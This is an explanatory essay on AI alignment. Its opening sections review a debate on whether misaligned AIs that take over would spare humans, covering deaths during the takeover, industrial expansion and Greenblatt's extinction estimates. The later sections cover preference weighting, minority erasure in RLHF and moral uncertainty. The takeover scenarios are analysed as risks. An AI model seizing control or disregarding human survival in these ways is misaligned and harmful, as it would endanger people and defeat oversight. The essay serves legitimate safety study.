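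### Whether the concern would be of the right kind

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that an AI would pick up any useful concern for humans. But even if it spent a billionth of the universe on "free people getting what they want", they expect people would probably not like the result, because the goal has too many interpretations. They illustrate this with three outcomes, which they don't offer as predictions. An AI could grant every wish within a small energy budget until somebody wished for humanity's destruction. It could decide that nearly all animals count equally as people, and build a paradise for nematodes, which are the most numerous. It could also put everyone into a simulation in which the first person to master the controls becomes a permanent dictator.

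Preferences can also distort one another. People who want to preserve nature might still remove parasites that cause agony if they could, and an AI that wanted to preserve humans might alter them to suit its other preferences. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore distinguish an AI that gives a low weight to all human values from one that has only some of them. The recommender system that optimised only two of its four attributes was an example of the second kind.

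Soares also doubts that humans are kind in the sense Christiano needs. He wrote that he might pay $5 to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same $5 could help the fish become creatures who understood friendship. An agent may not spend even a trillionth of its resources on something if it can spend that trillionth on a similar thing it likes better.

Christiano answered that ordinary people don't help others in this way. If they tried to help a weaker species and learned that it hated what they were doing, they would try something else. Respecting someone's preferences usually includes respecting their autonomy, and an AI could avoid killing people without working out what they would want after ideal reflection. Soares replied that people's preferences are inconsistent, so they might approve of every step toward an outcome they would have rejected at the start. Another participant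 suggested that an agent worried about this could leave the weaker species alone.

Christiano has the stronger argument on the narrow question of survival, because leaving people alone would be enough for them to survive. Soares moved partly towards his view and came to think it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep people but warp them in a direction it preferred. The only figure he gave was a probability of at least 1 in 1,000. Some of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as death. Soares doesn't count it as survival if an AI replaces people with an optimised imitation. Greenblatt doesn't count it as survival if the changes are drastic and made without informed consent, but he does count an upload as survival if the person would be fine with it on reflection.

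Oliver Habryka, who also took part in the exchange, expects concern for existing people to disappear as an AI reflects on its values. It might conclude that the minds alive now are nothing special compared with better ones it could create. *Moral extension risk* (2026) raises a similar worry. If humans matter more than animals because they are more intelligent or capable of richer experiences, an AI could create beings that matter more than humans for the same reasons. The AI might then do nothing to protect people, much as nobody counts the losses to squirrels before flooding a valley for a dam.

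If all beings above some threshold counted equally, the AI might still use all its resources to make as many beings as possible just above the threshold. *Moral extension risk* concludes that an AI would need a specific commitment to humanity's continuation. Christiano replied to Habryka that people wouldn't give up 99% of their kindness to existing creatures if they had longer to think. Even if he is right about people, an AI could reflect differently.

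### Small motives to do harm

A tiny motive could also be enough to make an AI kill people. Training gives an AI a great deal of information about humans, so it may acquire odd preferences about what to do with them or with Earth. The commenter who introduced the peaches suggested that an AI might rebuild Earth to maximise some measure of economic growth, beauty or obedience to the law, and kill everyone in the process. That might take as few resources as preserving people would. The fact that an AI would need few resources to keep people alive is therefore not enough to show that they would survive, because their survival depends on which small motives the AI has and how strong they are.

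Greenblatt thinks it is possible but unlikely that an AI would kill many people because it actively wanted them dead or drastically altered. He gives this an 8% chance, and a 4% chance that it would cause extinction. He expects that an AI reflecting on its goals would probably settle on something less specific than a preference about the people now alive. Habryka uses much the same reasoning to argue against expecting kind motives. Greenblatt can answer that respect for existing agents is a general principle that also covers humans. People could also survive an AI with some odd preferences, since it could move them to shelters before doing something else with Earth.

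The way people treat animals is less reassuring than Christiano's figure of a millionth suggests. Another participant in the debate pointed out that people spend much more on eating animals than on protecting them. Christiano thinks people kill cows because they gain something substantial from it, and wouldn't do so for arbitrarily small reasons. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* adds that a fully developed superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would have no comparable use for people. Before it reached that stage, it might still find them useful or dangerous.

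### When a small motive is not enough

An impatient AI might be unwilling to accept even a short delay. If it valued everything 5% less for each year of waiting, a one-month delay would lose it about 0.4% of its total value, roughly 4 million times the billionth in Greenblatt's estimate. Greenblatt adds that most impatient AIs would also be more willing to make deals with humans, and less interested in taking over because they would care less about the distant rewards.

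Competition between AIs could also lead an AI that cared slightly about people to let them die, because protecting them would mean losing to a rival that didn't care at all. A lead of a few days hardly changes the total resources available, but it may decide which AI gets them. Christiano considers such competition the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

Greenblatt still worries that an AI with only a small motive to save people might never get around to it, just as human organisations are bad at pursuing goals that need few resources but are very low priorities. He considers such neglect plausible but unlikely.

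The takeover itself could also kill people. A relatively weak AI might have to carry out deadly threats or kill large numbers of people to be sure of winning. After a complete victory, it could manage the danger from survivors more easily. Soares thought that killing everyone would be simpler than watching for attempts to build a rival AI, but Christiano estimated that even a moderately advanced civilisation could make serious trouble from humans very unlikely using much less than a trillionth of its resources. The argument that slight concern would keep people alive is therefore strongest for an AI that is already secure.

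Even if the first AIs were fairly kind, their successors might not be. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* (2025) describes a future in which Earth starts out as a protected zone. AIs can copy and modify themselves, and those that seize more resources have more descendants. Once the rest of the Solar System is in use, AIs that care only about expanding may try to take Earth. The post predicts that most biological humans will die out within 10 to 80 years, and calls 80 very unrealistic.

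Spending a billionth of their resources on people would hardly disadvantage AIs in this competition. A group that grew a billionth more slowly in each generation would be only 0.1% behind after a million generations. The greater danger is that a single aggressive group could attack Earth and nobody would be strong enough to stop it. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* assumes that AIs could coordinate to keep their values from drifting, so a small concern for people could last indefinitely. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff* agrees that coordination would probably solve the problem, but only if it happened while AIs that still cared about such things were dominant.

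### Greenblatt's estimates

Greenblatt combines these risks in a rough estimate of what would happen if misaligned AIs took over.

| Cause | Chance of extinction | Other deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 25% chance that a large fraction of people die, including the cases of extinction |
| A wish to kill or alter people | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5%, if expansion doesn't cause extinction | 25% of people die on average, on the same condition |
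| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average, including extinction |

He starts with an 85% chance that the AI has at least a small motive to keep people alive and a 20% chance that a small motive would not be enough to protect them from industrial expansion. That gives 0.85 × 0.8, or about a 70% chance that people are safe from expansion. He then allows for a 30% chance of a much stronger motive, worth more than a thousandth of the AI's resources, which reduces the 20% to about 15%. Since the AI might also not want to expand quickly, the chance that a large fraction of people die from expansion falls to about 25%.

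The 85% is the most disputed figure. One reader of the notes couldn't justify putting the chance of any motive to keep people alive above 10–15%. If that range replaced the 85% in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance of mass death from industrial expansion would be nearly 90%.

The 85% also includes motives other than concern. An AI might keep people alive because it expected to meet aliens who would trade for them, or because it suspected that it was in a simulation whose creators would reward it. *Why ASI Might Preserve Its Progenitors* argues that even a misaligned AI could have such reasons if it thought there was a non-negligible chance that these aliens or creators existed. People would then survive because of a small probability in the AI's beliefs, even though its objective gave them no weight.

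In comments on his notes, Greenblatt considered trade more important than kindness. He first put the chance that an AI would be slightly kind in the required sense at roughly 50%, and later at above 50%. If kindness were the AI's only motive for sparing people, a 50% chance of kindness and an 85% chance that it would be enough would give people about a 43% chance of surviving industrial expansion. By these figures, slight concern would greatly improve people's chances, but they would still be more likely than not to die if they relied on it alone.

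## Minimum weights for people, groups and moral views

A system that keeps everyone alive can still disregard most of what they want. When an agent acts for several principals, somebody has to decide how much each one's interests count, and a designer may want to guarantee each principal a minimum weight.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The usual reason for using weights at all is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It assumes that the principals and their agent all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility and agree on the probabilities. A policy is *Pareto-optimal* if no other policy would be better for one principal without being worse for another. Under these assumptions, a Pareto-optimal agent maximises a weighted sum of the principals' utilities:

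U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + …

The weights are fixed and nonnegative, but the theorem doesn't determine their size. Critch (2017) points out in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that a policy that serves one player and disregards the other is also Pareto-optimal. A minimum weight therefore needs another justification, such as fairness. It also needs a common scale for utility, because multiplying Bob's utilities by ten and dividing his weight by ten leaves every decision the same.

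Even with a common scale, a person with a positive weight may get nothing. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. If Alice's weight is r and Bob's is 1 − r, splitting the cake scores 20, giving it all to Alice scores 30r, and giving it all to Bob scores 30 × (1 − r). The robot therefore splits the cake only if r is between one third and two thirds. With a minimum weight of 30%, Alice could still get no cake.

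### When principals disagree about the facts

Critch and Russell then drop the assumption of shared beliefs. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. Neither cares about the colour, but they can bet on it by having the robot give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. By their own beliefs, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from splitting the cake.

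No robot with fixed weights can produce an arrangement that gives both of them 27. Critch and Russell prove that a Pareto-optimal agent must use each principal's own beliefs to judge how well an action serves that principal, and must adjust the weights as it observes the world:

new weight of j ∝ w_j × P_j(observations)

Here P_j is the probability that principal j assigned to the observations, given the agent's actions. The proof uses an imaginary coin toss at the start to decide whether Alice's beliefs are true and the agent should serve Alice, or Bob's are true and it should serve Bob. The best policy for this gamble is Pareto-optimal for the real principals. The weights change because the agent uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about how the coin landed.

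The weights can change quickly. Suppose two principals start with equal weights, and on each of three days the first gives a probability of 0.9 to what happens and the second gives it 0.1. Their weights are then in the ratio 0.9³ to 0.1³, or 729 to 1, so the second principal has 0.14% of the total. After six such days, the ratio is 531,441 to 1. A principal who gave probability zero to something that happened would drop to a weight of zero and stay there, so following Cromwell's rule protects a principal's influence as well as their beliefs.

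### A floor under the loser

A large enough minimum weight would protect the loser of the bet. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob's weight falls to 10%. A minimum of 40% would raise it enough that the robot would split the cake. But Alice and Bob would know this in advance, so each would expect 20 from the robot instead of 27, and both would vote against the minimum before seeing the cake. A minimum below one third wouldn't change what the robot does, so Bob would still get no cake if it's red.

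One argument for the floor is that the gain from betting exists only because Alice and Bob disagree. Whatever the colour, the bet produces a total utility of 30 and splitting the cake produces 40. If q is the true probability of red, Alice's expected utility from the bet is 30q and Bob's is 30 × (1 − q), so they can't both be 27. Someone with no idea of the colour would expect each of them to get 15. Adding up their utilities requires a view about how to compare people, but so does setting a floor.

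The party that loses the bets may also stop cooperating. Critch and Russell note that such contracts work only if the principals remain willing to honour them after the bets are settled. A company with 0.14% of the influence over a shared AI system has little reason to keep paying for it. Critch lists this as a limit of the theorem, which ignores what each party could get by leaving. If either side can leave, they may not reach any agreement without a minimum weight that makes staying worthwhile.

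The theorem also requires each principal to know what the other believes and to see no reason to change their own mind. If Alice is confident only because she saw the baker's order, Bob would want that information before betting. Critch suggests that principals could trade information for weight, but warns that they may have reasons to misreport their beliefs. A minimum weight limits what a principal can lose through ignorance or deception. It also protects people who never agreed to the bet, such as a family's children or an AI system's future users.

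### How a single reward model erases a minority

Developers of language models rarely write down a weight for each person. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people called annotators compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Training then pushes the language model towards answers with high predicted reward. If annotators disagree because they want different things, the reward model has to combine their preferences into a single score.

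A minority can lose influence at each stage. According to a survey by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, many well-known systems keep only the majority's choice when annotators disagree, then train the reward model on it. If three random annotators vote on each comparison, a group that is 10% of annotators will have a majority in only 2.8% of comparisons.

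Without this step, an idealised reward model ranks answers by their *Borda score*, the probability that a random annotator prefers the answer to a random alternative. This rule tends to favour compromises that nobody strongly dislikes, so the largest group's favourite doesn't always rank first. The ranking also depends on which alternatives the developers include, so adding near-copies of an answer can change it.

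Optimisation can then turn a narrow lead into a monopoly. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, give the example of two answers that 51% and 49% of annotators prefer. A model that simply maximises reward will always give the first. Standard RLHF adds a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model before this stage of training. The best policy under that penalty is:

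π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β)

Here r(y) is the reward for answer y, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If 60% of annotators prefer one of two answers and the reference model finds both equally likely, a β of 1 preserves the 60–40 split, while a β of 0.1 turns it into about 98–2. The minority's answer still has a positive probability, but few users will see it.

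The reference model adds its own bias. If it gives the minority's answer 1% and the reward model gives it 49%, RLHF with β = 1 leaves that answer at about 1%. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme case *preference collapse*. They found that when reference models compared two of their own answers, they often put nearly all the probability on one, possibly because a longer answer's probability is the product of more token probabilities and is therefore much lower.

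### Experiments on minority preferences

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on how badly a single reward model serves a group, which rises as the group's share of annotators shrinks and its preferences become more distinctive. They then trained GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews using preferences from two artificial groups. The majority, which accounted for 80% of the data, preferred positive reviews, and the minority preferred short ones. After ordinary RLHF, the model's reviews were very positive but did not reflect the minority's preference for brevity.

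A larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. As one group came to outnumber the other, the reward model got worse at predicting the smaller group's choices.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

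When the majority outnumbered the minority 10 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's choices less accurately than a coin toss would have. To fix this, Chakraborty and colleagues first sort annotators into groups by assigning each one to whichever of several reward models best predicts their choices, retraining the models on their assigned annotators, and repeating. They then train the language model to do better for whichever group is currently worst off, a step they call MaxMin.

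In the three pairs of groups tested, the minority preferred the MaxMin model's answers to the original Tulu model's in 56% to 60% of comparisons. A model trained with one reward model on 10-to-1 data won only 45% to 46% of the same comparisons against Tulu. The majority did about as well or better under MaxMin. With only 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, but the minority gained in all three pairs. GPT-4 played both groups in each pair from written descriptions, and real annotators would be harder to sort into groups.

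Xiao and colleagues changed the penalty instead. Their version rewards variety so that the best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to exp(r), which keeps a 51–49 preference at 51–49. Applying this to every possible string of text would also encourage nonsense, so they limited it to answers with a high enough probability under the reference model. The average divergence between the language model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. The Llama model's answers also became more than twice as long. The method can't restore a preference that the reward model failed to learn.

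### Representing a split of opinion

More recently, Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025) try to preserve disagreement without asking which group each annotator belongs to. In *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, they train several reward models so that, for example, if 70% of annotators prefer an answer, reward models with 70% of the combined weight prefer it too. Developers can then use each reward model to train a separate language model, and users can see several answers or choose which model to use. The number of reward models needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of annotators. In experiments, these sets of reward models matched the annotators' split of opinion better than the best possible single reward model.

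Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, aim for proportional representation. An option's most devoted supporters choose it in every comparison, so their share of the population can't exceed the option's lowest vote share against any rival. Kim and colleagues call this limit u and give each option a probability proportional to it:

π(i) = u_i / Σ u_j

The method was tested on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. People preferred ordinary RLHF's recommendations to a random choice 78% of the time, but at least one group of fans never got its favourite. The figure for the proportional method was 60%, but every film's fans got their favourite at least 49% as often as strict proportionality would require. An adjustable setting moves the system between these two results.

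Kim and colleagues' results for language models were less clear. With artificial preferences about colours, the worst-represented group got 9% of its proportional share under their method and none under a standard method. On general instructions, it got 14% under their method and 13% under the standard one when the groups differed in the level of expertise they wanted, and 50% and 38% when they differed in style. Some of this shortfall is unavoidable, because different populations can produce identical pairwise comparisons. Kim and colleagues prove that with M options, no method using only such data can guarantee every group more than 2/M of its share.

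A model can match a population's overall views while misrepresenting groups within it. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) describe two equal groups, where 80% of one and 20% of the other prefer option A. A model that reverses the two figures still matches the overall 50–50 split. A developer who sets a minimum for a group therefore has to measure results for that group. Of the 70 works in Wu and Bodhwani's survey, only 29 specified both the kind of pluralism sought and the real population that defined success.

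*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) stresses that every pluralistic method depends on first learning how preferences differ, and that the choice of answers shown to annotators can strongly affect what a survey finds. If both answers in every pair reflect the majority's outlook, the minority can't express its preference.

### Three rules for protecting a minority

An example can show how the rules differ. An AI system chooses one kind of music each day for an office of 100 workers. Ninety workers rate pop at 10, film soundtracks at 7 and jazz at 0. The other ten rate pop at 0, soundtracks at 6 and jazz at 10.

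| Rule | Music | Majority's average rating | Minority's average rating | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights proportional to numbers | Pop | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Minimum weight of 20% for the minority | Pop | 10 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Minimum weight of 40% for the minority | Soundtracks | 7 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Best single choice for the worst-off group | Soundtracks | 7 | 6 | 6.9 |
| Proportional representation | Pop on 90% of days, jazz on 10% | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

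A minimum weight has no effect here until it passes one third, for the same reason that a small weight didn't get Alice any cake. An agent that adds up reported utilities also rewards exaggeration, since it does more for people who claim to care more. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) finds this problem in a model of ordinary RLHF, where annotators can change the result by overstating the strength of their preferences. Putting everyone's ratings on the same scale limits this but hides real differences in how much people care.

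Serving the worst-off group doesn't require choosing a weight. In the office, it takes 3 points from each of 90 people to give 6 points to each of 10 others, which reduces total satisfaction by 210. A single worker with extreme tastes could cause a much larger loss. If that worker rated all music at 0 and silence at 10, and everyone else rated silence at 1, the whole office would sit in silence.

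This rule also needs more information than the usual training data contains. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers. They might all be indifferent, or they might be two groups with strong opposing views. According to the survey by Halpern and colleagues, one comparison per person can't distinguish these cases, but two can under mild conditions.

Proportional representation gives the jazz fans one day in ten but never plays the soundtracks that everyone finds tolerable. Kim and colleagues' version counts only first choices, but it has only pairwise comparisons to work from, so it would play pop on 82% of days and jazz and soundtracks on 9% each. Proportionality is also unsuitable for harmful requests. If 5% of annotators wanted a model to help with poisoning, it shouldn't help 5% of the time. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues show how to remove reward models that disagree unusually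 often with the population while limiting the loss of accuracy, but this could also remove models that represent a harmless minority with unusual tastes.

### Fake people and divided groups

Once people know the rule, they can try to exploit it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes annotators as strategic agents and argues that developers should design data collection with manipulation in mind. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that people can gain by misreporting their preferences under MaxMin-RLHF and under a method that maximises total welfare. Under the welfare method, a single dishonest annotator can make the result almost arbitrarily bad by claiming to care strongly about a feature that matters to nobody.

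Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any method that removes every incentive for annotators to lie achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case, where k is the number of annotators. They get better guarantees by using the median of the annotators' estimated preferences, under extra assumptions about the available policies and data. A median is hard for one person to move, but it may give a small minority no influence.

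A minimum weight for each group gives people a reason to split into smaller groups. If every group in the office gets at least 5%, the ten jazz fans can register as seven groups devoted to different styles and collect 35%, enough to replace pop with soundtracks. Splitting wouldn't help them under proportional representation, because their shares would still add up to 10%. It also wouldn't help under the rule that serves the worst-off group, because seven groups with identical tastes are exactly as well off as one. But inventing a single group that hates everything except jazz could help them a lot under that rule.

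Fake accounts also defeat proportional representation. If the ten jazz fans created 50 fake accounts, they would control 60 of 150 votes, and jazz would play on 40% of days. Designers can avoid the problem of divided groups by giving minimum weights to individuals, but they still have to verify that each person is real.

Another defence, from research on online voting, is to require more than a simple majority for any change. *Safe Voting* (2020) cites a result that if everyone votes and up to 20% of voters might be fake, a 60% threshold ensures that a proposal can't pass without the support of most real voters. According to *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), this approach can work when up to a third of voters are fake. Beyond that, even unanimous real voters couldn't be sure of passing a proposal. The defence favours the status quo, so it offers little to a minority that the current system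 neglects.

### Uncertainty between moral views

An agent may also have to divide its weight between moral views. Someone could be fairly sure that only the welfare of existing people matters, but think there is some chance that future people matter equally. A common proposal is to maximise *expected choiceworthiness*. The choiceworthiness CW of an action a under a moral view i measures how strongly that view favours the action, and p_i is the probability that the view is correct:

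EC(a) = Σ p_i × CW_i(a)

Under this rule, a view with a very small probability can determine the choice if the stakes are large enough on that view. Suppose a donor is 99.9% confident in a view on which funding a clinic is 100 units better than funding research, and 0.1% confident in a view on which research is a million units better. The clinic's expected advantage is 99.9 units and the research's is 1,000, so the donor funds the research. The donor would do the same for any difference above 99,900 units on the unlikely view.

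This is a form of fanaticism. It resembles Pascal's mugging, except that nobody has to lie and no observation would clearly show which view is right. A probability floor would make the problem worse by inflating the unlikely view's influence, as it inflated the engineer's estimate of the reactor risk.

The calculation also assumes that the two views share a unit, but there is no agreed way to compare the wrongness of breaking a promise under one theory with the loss of a life under another. One response is to rescale every view so that the gap between its best and worst options is 1. A view held at 0.1% then changes the decision only if the other view's preference between the options is smaller than about 0.001 on that scale. However, if the stakes are larger under one view than the other, rescaling removes that difference from the calculation.

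### The moral parliament

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that an agent could imagine a parliament in which each moral view has delegates in proportion to its probability. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord developed the idea in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2021). In the version they favour, delegates can make deals before they vote, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. In a parliament of 1,000, a view with a probability of 0.1% has one delegate, however large the stakes it claims.

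Deals let delegates for a minority view win on the issues they care about most. For example, suppose one view has 90% of the delegates and another has 10%, and they must decide on foreign aid and animal farming. The majority values winning on aid at 100 and on farming at 5, while the minority values winning on aid at 5 and on farming at 100. Without a deal, the minority has a 10% chance of winning each issue. If the majority gives up farming in return for the minority's votes on aid, its expected value rises by 10 on aid and falls by 4.5 on farming. The minority's rises by 90 on farming and falls by 0.5 on aid.

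A view held at 0.1% could offer the larger view a gain of only 0.1 on aid, so it would win concessions only on issues that the larger view valued at about 0.1 or less. It wouldn't have more votes to offer if it claimed that the stakes were a million times higher. Minority views in the parliament therefore win concessions mainly where the other views lose little.

An agent that chooses by lottery will occasionally do something it considers 99.9% likely to be wrong. To avoid this, Bostrom proposed that the delegates bargain as if the vote were a lottery, but that the agent then take the option with the most votes. A view with very little weight then gets nothing if its delegates fail to make a deal. The outcome also depends on which issues come up together, since a delegate with only one issue to vote on has nothing to trade. Delegates for a view that forbids compromise may refuse to bargain.

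### Bargaining between views

Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt replace the informal deals with a formula in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. They use the economist John Nash's solution to bargaining problems, with each view's bargaining power equal to its probability. The agent chooses the option x that maximises:

Π (u_i(x) − d_i)^(p_i)

Here u_i(x) is the value of option x according to view i, and d_i is the value, according to that view, of what happens if there is no agreement. Multiplying all of one view's values by a million changes every option's score by the same factor, so the decision stays the same. The agent therefore doesn't need a common unit to compare the views, and exaggerating a view's stakes in this way doesn't give it more influence.

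In one example, two moral views bargain over how to divide a budget between two causes. Each view values only its own cause, in proportion to its funding, and failing to agree has a value of zero. Each cause then gets a share equal to its view's probability, so a view held at 0.1% gets 0.1% of the money. Under expected choiceworthiness, the whole budget would go to whichever view had the larger product of probability and stakes.

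The formula can still give a tiny view too much power when options are indivisible. Suppose one option is worth 100 to a view held with 99.9% credence and nothing to a view held with 0.1% credence, and another option is worth 1 to each. The product is zero for the first option, so the agent chooses the second. Allowing lotteries fixes this, because the best lottery picks the second option only about 0.1% of the time.

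Choosing d_i is harder. A view that would do well without an agreement can get more from one, so the designer's assumption about what happens when bargaining fails affects every result. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also note that the recommendation can depend on whether the views bargain over one decision or over everything the agent will ever do. Like rescaling, the method gives no extra weight to a view under which the stakes really are larger. A designer has to decide whether missing a real difference in stakes is worse than letting a very unlikely view control the agent.

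### Beings that may be sentient

Some beings can't bargain or vote, and nobody knows whether they have interests. In *Moral Consideration for AI Systems by 2030* (2023), Jeff Sebo and Robert Long argue that people should give at least some moral consideration to any being with a non-negligible chance of being *sentient*, meaning capable of experiences that feel good or bad. For the sake of argument, they count a chance of one in 1,000 as non-negligible, and they argue that some AI systems will meet this standard by 2030.

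The threshold is low enough that a sceptic about AI sentience might accept that a system meets it. If sentience had ten independent requirements and a system had a 50% chance of meeting each, its chance of being sentient would be 1 in 1,024, just below the threshold. People already take precautions against risks of this size to others. For example, a driver with a one-in-1,000 chance of killing someone on a trip should stay at home.

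Sebo and Long's rule requires consideration only above a 0.1% probability of sentience. One objection is that any exact threshold is arbitrary, because nobody can measure this probability well enough to distinguish 0.09% from 0.11%. In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch avoids a numerical cut-off and asks whether the evidence supports a realistic possibility of sentience and, if it does, which precautions would be proportionate. This approach still requires judgement, but people have to explain which evidence persuades them.

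A threshold can also exclude too much. About 10 quintillion insects are alive at any time. If they had a one-in-10,000 chance of being sentient, the expected number of sentient insects would be a quadrillion, but a rule that ignored probabilities below 0.1% would give them no weight. Someone who counts expected welfare would find this unacceptable, while someone worried about fanaticism might see excluding such cases as the purpose of a threshold.

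For AI systems, the opposite danger may be greater, because their owners can copy them. If each copy had a 0.1% chance of being sentient and would then matter as much as a person, 8 trillion copies would have the same expected weight as 8 billion people. Probably either all the copies would be sentient or none would, so there would be a 99.9% chance that people were making sacrifices for copies that weren't sentient. Developers can also train a system to say that it suffers, whether or not it does. A company that wanted more influence could therefore create claimants, much as the jazz fans created fake accounts.

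Sebo and Long's conclusion requires giving AI systems some consideration, but not giving each copy the weight of a person. This could begin with studying whether a system has interests and avoiding treatment that would be cruel if it did. These steps take few resources compared with giving AI systems votes or a share of public money. A low threshold for taking a possibility seriously is easier to defend if the possibility gets a small weight at first, which rises only with better evidence.
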